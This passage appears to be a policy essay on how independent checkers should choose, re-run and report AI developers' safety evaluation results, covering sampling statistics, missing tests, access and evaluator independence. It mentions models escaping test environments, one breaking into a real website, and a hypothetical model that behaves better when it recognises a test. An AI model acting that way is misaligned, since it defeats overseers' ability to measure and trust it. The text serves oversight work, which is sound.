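| Both | 5% | 12.3 |

The estimate averages three, which is correct, but it is usually close to one or three and occasionally above ten. A checker who gets 12 can't tell from the number alone whether low-scoring results contain many errors or the draw happened to include the only one. The standard error is roughly nine, and nearly all of it comes from the hacking test.

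Logic alone gives wider limits than the statistical ones. If the two draws didn't overlap, the checker has re-run 12 results and found three wrong. Any of the other 28 could also be wrong, so the true number of wrong results is between three and 31. Shekhar and colleagues combine limits of this kind with statistical ones, which helps most when a few large items make up most of the total.

The equal-chance picks make the estimate more stable. They give every result at least a one in 12 chance of selection, so no error can count as more than 12. If the checker had used all eight picks in the weighted draw, the error in the hacking test would have counted as 22.5. Henderson and colleagues address the same problem by setting a minimum probability for each risk group.

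Another option is to estimate the error rate from the three equal-chance picks alone, which avoids the weights but discards most of the evidence. In the tax simulations, estimates from only the random tenth of a program's audits had a standard deviation of 37% of the true value, compared with 31% for the best-performing version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, which also used the weighted audits.

The checker should publish its findings on the four deciding results separately from those on the other 36. Readers can then distinguish the one confirmed failure among the deciding results from the estimate that 11 of the others are wrong.

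### Extending the sample

The failed monitor test needs no further sampling. The developer relied on that test to conclude that someone would notice subversive reasoning, so it has to reconsider that conclusion regardless of the other 39 results.

For the hacking test, the checker should look for other results with the same fault, as the FRC suggests when errors share a feature. Suppose the faulty program also scored five other results. If the developer has kept the model's answers, the checker can rescore them without running the model. In this example, the checker does so and finds three more wrong results.

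The checker now knows that the program spoiled four results in total, but it should still publish the original estimate of 12 and list the extra errors beside it. Replacing the 9.2 with four would lower the estimate to about seven, and estimates made this way would be too low on average. The checker examined the program only because the draw picked one of the four results. If the draw had missed them all, they would have counted as zero, so counting them as four whenever the draw finds one gives an average below four.

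The developer may say that the hacking test was a one-off and ask the checker to leave it out. The FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest of the list. Here, the other three errors already show that the hacking test wasn't a one-off.

Other low-scoring results may have different faults, and only more random picks can show how common these are. Suppose 20 low-scoring results remain that nobody has re-run and that did not go through the faulty program. The checker draws six of them with equal chances. If eight of the 20 were wrong, all six re-runs would confirm the original results only about 2% of the time, so six confirmations would be good evidence against an error rate that high. If five were wrong, this would happen about 13% of the time,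 so the checker couldn't rule out five errors.

Those six re-runs would raise the total from 12 to 18. The checker and whoever pays for the work should therefore agree on the rule and its budget before the first result comes in. If they wait until an error appears, the developer will have a reason to argue for stopping, and the checker may have one to argue for more work.

Election law offers examples of such rules. As Hall and colleagues described the law in 2009, Tennessee officials who found a difference of more than 1% had to count another 3% of precincts. If the difference persisted, the law allowed them to count more but did not require it. Minnesota had a stricter rule, under which a difference of more than half a percent led to a count of three more precincts, then of the whole county if the problem recurred, and in serious cases to a full recount. Hall and colleagues still criticised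 the fixed triggers because they did not account for chance in which precincts were drawn or for how close the contest was.

They prefer a "risk-limiting" audit, which has a large, pre-set chance of leading to a full hand count whenever that count would change the winner. An audit designed only to find at least one error doesn't guarantee that chance, because officials may find the error and then do nothing. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep counting until they have strong evidence that the outcome is right or have counted every ballot.

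Hall and colleagues report four pilot audits in California in 2008, each with at least a 75% chance of leading to a full count if the outcome was wrong. The share of batches counted varied greatly with the size and closeness of the contest. Officials counted 14 of 544 batches in a Marin County contest with a 19% margin, and 12 of 18 in a much smaller contest with a 5% margin.

An AI checker can seldom re-run all 40 results, the equivalent of a full count, but it can shift the work to the developer. The FRC lets auditors who can't draw a conclusion from their sample ask the company's managers to investigate the errors, look for others and correct them. An AI checker could likewise refuse to confirm the system card until the developer has repeated the doubtful tests, and then draw a new random sample from the corrected results.

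The checker also has to be careful about when to stop. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If the checker recalculates the interval after every re-run and stops as soon as the result looks satisfactory, the true error rate will be outside the interval more than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to be misled.

Shekhar and colleagues avoid this with a "confidence sequence", a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step. Auditors draw one item at a time, recalculate after each, and stop when the interval is as narrow as they need. The draw can remain weighted, and auditors can change the weights as they learn, as long as they set the chances for each pick before making it. An AI checker would then continue until reaching a target, such as knowing the error rate to within ten percentage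 points, instead of extending the sample by exactly six re-runs. With only 40 results, reaching that target could mean re-running most of the list, so the agreement also needs a maximum number of re-runs.

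## Who should make the selection, and what can it miss?

The developer writes the list of results that the checker draws from, and that list may be incomplete. If the developer ran 43 tests but included only 40 in the system card, the checker can't select the other three, whatever weights it uses.

### Tests that never reached the list

To check that recorded sales happened, a financial auditor picks entries in the accounts and looks for the delivery notes behind them. To find missing entries, the auditor works in the other direction, starting from delivery notes or suppliers' bills and looking for the matching entries. A company that hides a debt has no entry for it, but the supplier will still have sent a bill, which the company may pay a few weeks after the year ends. Auditors therefore also go through the first payments of the new year.

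An AI developer's computer cluster keeps a log of each job, typically with the model version, the start time and the person who launched it. The checker can draw evaluation jobs at random from the months before the release and trace each one to a result in the system card or a reason for leaving it out. Many of the reasons will be good, since runs crash, staff try out half-finished tests, and some tests use an early version of the model that the developer never releases. If a result was left out because the score looked wrong, the checker will need to discuss it further with the developer.

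Tracing a job might take minutes, while a re-run takes days, so the checker can trace far more jobs than it can re-run. Suppose the log holds 500 evaluation jobs, and 25 of them belong to tests that the system card doesn't mention. If the checker traces 40 jobs drawn at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

The developer keeps this log too, so the checker needs something to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public records that auditors should see. If the logged jobs add up to only 70% of the computing time recorded as evaluation in the company's accounts, the checker should ask about the rest. This comparison can reveal a missing hacking exercise, in which a single attempt may use 100 million tokens, but not a missing quiz, because 200 answers of 2,000 tokens each use only 400,000 tokens, too few to notice in the total.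 Payments to participants are probably the best evidence of a laboratory trial.

A list that names every test can also omit important runs. A developer might run a test five times and report only the lowest score, or test the model only with its safeguards switched on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that testing only with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around them. The list should therefore have a separate line for each combination of test, model version and set-up, and each line should give the number of runs.

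### Results too vaguely described to repeat

Even a complete list may not give the checker enough information to repeat the evaluations on it. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined 61 claims about model performance, safety and reliability, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could verify each claim from the information released with it. Only about 13 claims (21%) passed. The rest failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, or lack of access to the evaluation's context.

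Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to rank companies. The figure also applies to an outsider who has only published documents, whereas a checker inside the company could ask for the missing prompts.

STREAM is an attempt to get such details into the system card in the first place. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and began with benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A developer that follows the standard reports, among other things:

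- how many questions the test had and how the developer scored them
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer fixed them in advance
- how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them

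One of their examples shows how much a missing detail could matter. ProtocolQA is a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it made the questions open-ended so the test would be harder and more realistic, and it disclosed the change. If it hadn't, a checker who downloaded the public version would have run an easier test and might have accused OpenAI of reporting too low a score.

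STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not make every result repeatable, because some tests use private models, software or questions. Where details would help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

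These gaps affect some results on the list more than others. Public quizzes have published questions and scoring rules, so anyone can repeat them. The tests behind a decision about safeguards are more likely to involve secret questions, unreleased models or a company's own monitoring software. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*) that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. As an example, Holz cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside those companies could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

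A checker who re-runs whatever the system card describes well enough will therefore tend to pick the quizzes. Suppose only eight of the 40 results can be repeated from the card, and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 20% of the other 32. A checker who re-ran all eight would estimate about two errors in the whole list, when there are about seven. The developer would also learn that a vague description keeps a result from being checked.

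The checker can avoid this by choosing results first and asking for details afterwards. All 40 results stay on the list, and if a poorly described one is drawn, the developer has to supply the missing details. If it doesn't, the checker publishes the result as unconfirmed and gives the reason.

### Developer, checker or third body

A developer shouldn't choose which of its own results are re-run, because it knows its tests better than anyone and could leave out the results it doubts. It knows what each test would cost to repeat, which involve dangerous material, and which scores its own staff doubt. If four of the 40 results are wrong, a random selection of 12 will include at least one of them 78% of the time. A developer that suspects which four they are can reduce that chance to zero by not selecting them. The developer could still add results to the checker's selection, and an honest one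 might name those it is least sure of.

Developers now control much of the choice, at least indirectly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. METR's arrangement with OpenAI divides the choice between them. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, the first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

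A checker that makes the whole selection itself can choose the results that the developer's argument depends on. But it also has its own interests, since it may prefer cheap tests or want to be invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, partly for this reason. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a present evaluation, and that its check on employment misses pending job offers. For example, an evaluator might receive a generous job offer from the company midway through the work and worry about losing both the job and any later invitations.

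An evaluator in that position could mislead readers by choosing 12 results that are likely to hold, even though every published re-run would be accurate. Readers could detect this only if the checker had committed to a selection rule beforehand.

The third possibility is a body that neither sells audits nor builds models. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. In the experiment in Gujarat, auditors became more truthful after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. This supports the idea, although the experiment changed several things at once.

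In Europe, a public authority already has some of the necessary powers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and set the deadline. This can include access to the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the company's employees can reach. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and when it judges their independence it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it doesn't choose the experts. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) expected the detailed list of powers to prevent long legal battles over what "access" means.

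The regulation's rules on evaluations don't say which results to test, and an authority would know less about a developer's tests than the developer or an embedded checker does. It might also choose slowly or pick whatever is in the news. Dividing the work would avoid most of these problems. The outside body would appoint and pay the checker, approve the selection rule and run the lottery. The checker would trace the argument and score the results, and the developer would supply costs and warn about hazards. Until such a body exists for American developers, the best available substitute is a checker who publishes its selection rule in advance.

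### Access, time and notice

A developer that has no say in the selection can still shape it through the working conditions it sets, such as the time allowed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two people have ten staff days in a working week, which is enough for five two-day tests but not for a laboratory trial that takes 50 days.

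Limits on access have similar effects. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, which can make a score more precise for the same number of runs. At the highest, they can inspect the model's inner workings and train it further. Charnock and colleagues think the highest level may suit cases where the decision to deploy a model depends on evaluation results, as it does with deciding results. A checker with only the lowest level couldn't repeat a test like OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

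The developer needs some notice of a re-run, because it has to keep the right model version running and reserve computing time. But a checker that requests the prompts for only 12 of 40 tests reveals which 12 it will re-run. It can avoid this by requesting the files for all 40 before drawing the 12.

The developer may also be able to watch the re-runs on its own servers. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they log and keep outside evaluators' interactions with unreleased models, one answered that it could avoid keeping data on request, but not for every model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless the evaluators have privacy. The European Commission can order a provider to switch off any logging that would trace the Commission's access,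 but private checkers have to negotiate for that.

### Whom the checker answers to

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want companies to:

- rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
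- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of funding
- give them the access of highly privileged employees

None of the five mentions how to choose among results. The fourth comes closest because it covers retaliation for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods", which should include deciding to re-run an awkward test. The third would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

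Current pilots meet some of these conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and it will send an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its staff can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, which might reveal unreported tests.

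But OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. It can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a much wider category than the Forum's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

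Anthropic's arrangement with METR is looser. Anthropic promises "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a team of six. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the company as saying that it can't veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

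Anthropic also has a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. Accenture's main business includes helping companies adopt AI, so whether it meets the Forum's first condition depends on its other work with Anthropic.

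Critics of OpenAI's pilots object mostly to their narrowness. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Limited access to employees matters most to a checker when the list is incomplete. The quickest way to learn about an abandoned test is to ask an engineer who remembers it, but the engineer is unlikely to mention it with a company representative listening.

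OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't address the objection that the company under examination decides each request.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out design details that competitors would like to know. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests helps evaluators measure its full ability, but it would also be useful to criminals.

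A re-run can cause damage. In one case described by OpenAI, an outside test told models to find hidden information in a simulated network, but a set-up mistake had connected the environment to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Repeating a hacking test in a new environment creates another chance for such a mistake.

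Independent re-runs also take up staff time at the developer, where someone has to prepare files, answer questions and supervise visitors, often while the company is trying to finish a release. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries can handle most of this: temporary accounts, secure reading rooms, confidentiality agreements and one employee who coordinates the visit.

These concerns justify limits on where and how a checker works, and on the total amount of work, but not letting the developer pick the results. The two sides could agree on 12 re-runs, at most 30 days of the developer's staff time, and a rule that hacking tests stay on the developer's isolated machines. The checker would then have to use the developer's software for those tests and disclose this. If the developer considers a result too dangerous to share with the checker, a government institute could re-run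 it instead.

### Errors that a re-run repeats

A re-run repeats a badly chosen test or weak elicitation, even with full access, a complete list and a fair draw. Suppose that two of the 40 scores are wrong because someone made a mistake in running the test, and eight others are misleading because the test was badly chosen or the elicitation was weak. A checker who re-ran all 40 perfectly would find the two mistakes but confirm the eight misleading scores.

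If testing changes a model's behaviour, a re-run will also repeat that change. In a hypothetical case, a model disobeys its instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks but only 1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises this test in nine runs out of ten. The developer and the checker will both measure about 1.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). More re-runs would make them surer of that figure but bring it no closer to 10%. Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

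A review of methods can reveal a badly chosen test, and the records of failed attempts can reveal weak elicitation. If a model behaves differently when tested, the most useful evidence comes from outside the tests. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI will examine records from a real training run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A checker with money for 12 re-runs may do better to carry out ten and spend the rest on looking for this kind of evidence, particularly if the results used to choose safeguards come from tests the model can easily recognise.

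### What the checker should publish

A reader who sees only "11 of 12 results confirmed" can't tell whether the checker chose those 12 carefully or for convenience. The table uses invented figures to show what the checker could publish instead.

| Item | Published statement |
|---|---|
| List | 40 results, fixed on March 1; 40 of 500 logged evaluation jobs traced, of which one led to a test missing from the system card |
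| Selection rule | All deciding results, then a risk-weighted draw, then an equal-chance draw; rule published on February 15 |
| Numbers chosen | Four deciding, five risk-weighted, three equal-chance |
| Outcome | Ten confirmed, one not confirmed, one not repeated |
| Refusals | The developer declined to share the questions for one risk-weighted pick |
| Substitutions | None |
| Not supported | Any claim about later model versions, internal-only models, or whether the tests measure the right abilities |

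The refusal belongs in the table even if the developer had a good reason for it. If the checker had replaced that result with an easier one without saying so, it could have reported 11 confirmations.

Publishing the full list may be risky if a test's name reveals a dangerous method. The checker can use a neutral label, such as "biology test 7", and have an independent body confirm what it stands for, much as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for sensitive details in system cards. Brundage and colleagues would also allow public reports to be redacted, with the complete version going to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators.

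The developer should see the findings before publication and have a chance to correct factual errors. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's principles is to allow time to fix findings before they are published. That makes sense for a security hole. If the finding is a wrong score, the checker should print the original figure beside the corrected one so that the public record still shows the developer's mistake.

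A last column could record what the developer did about each failure. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked at 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without saying so, but readers can't tell which.
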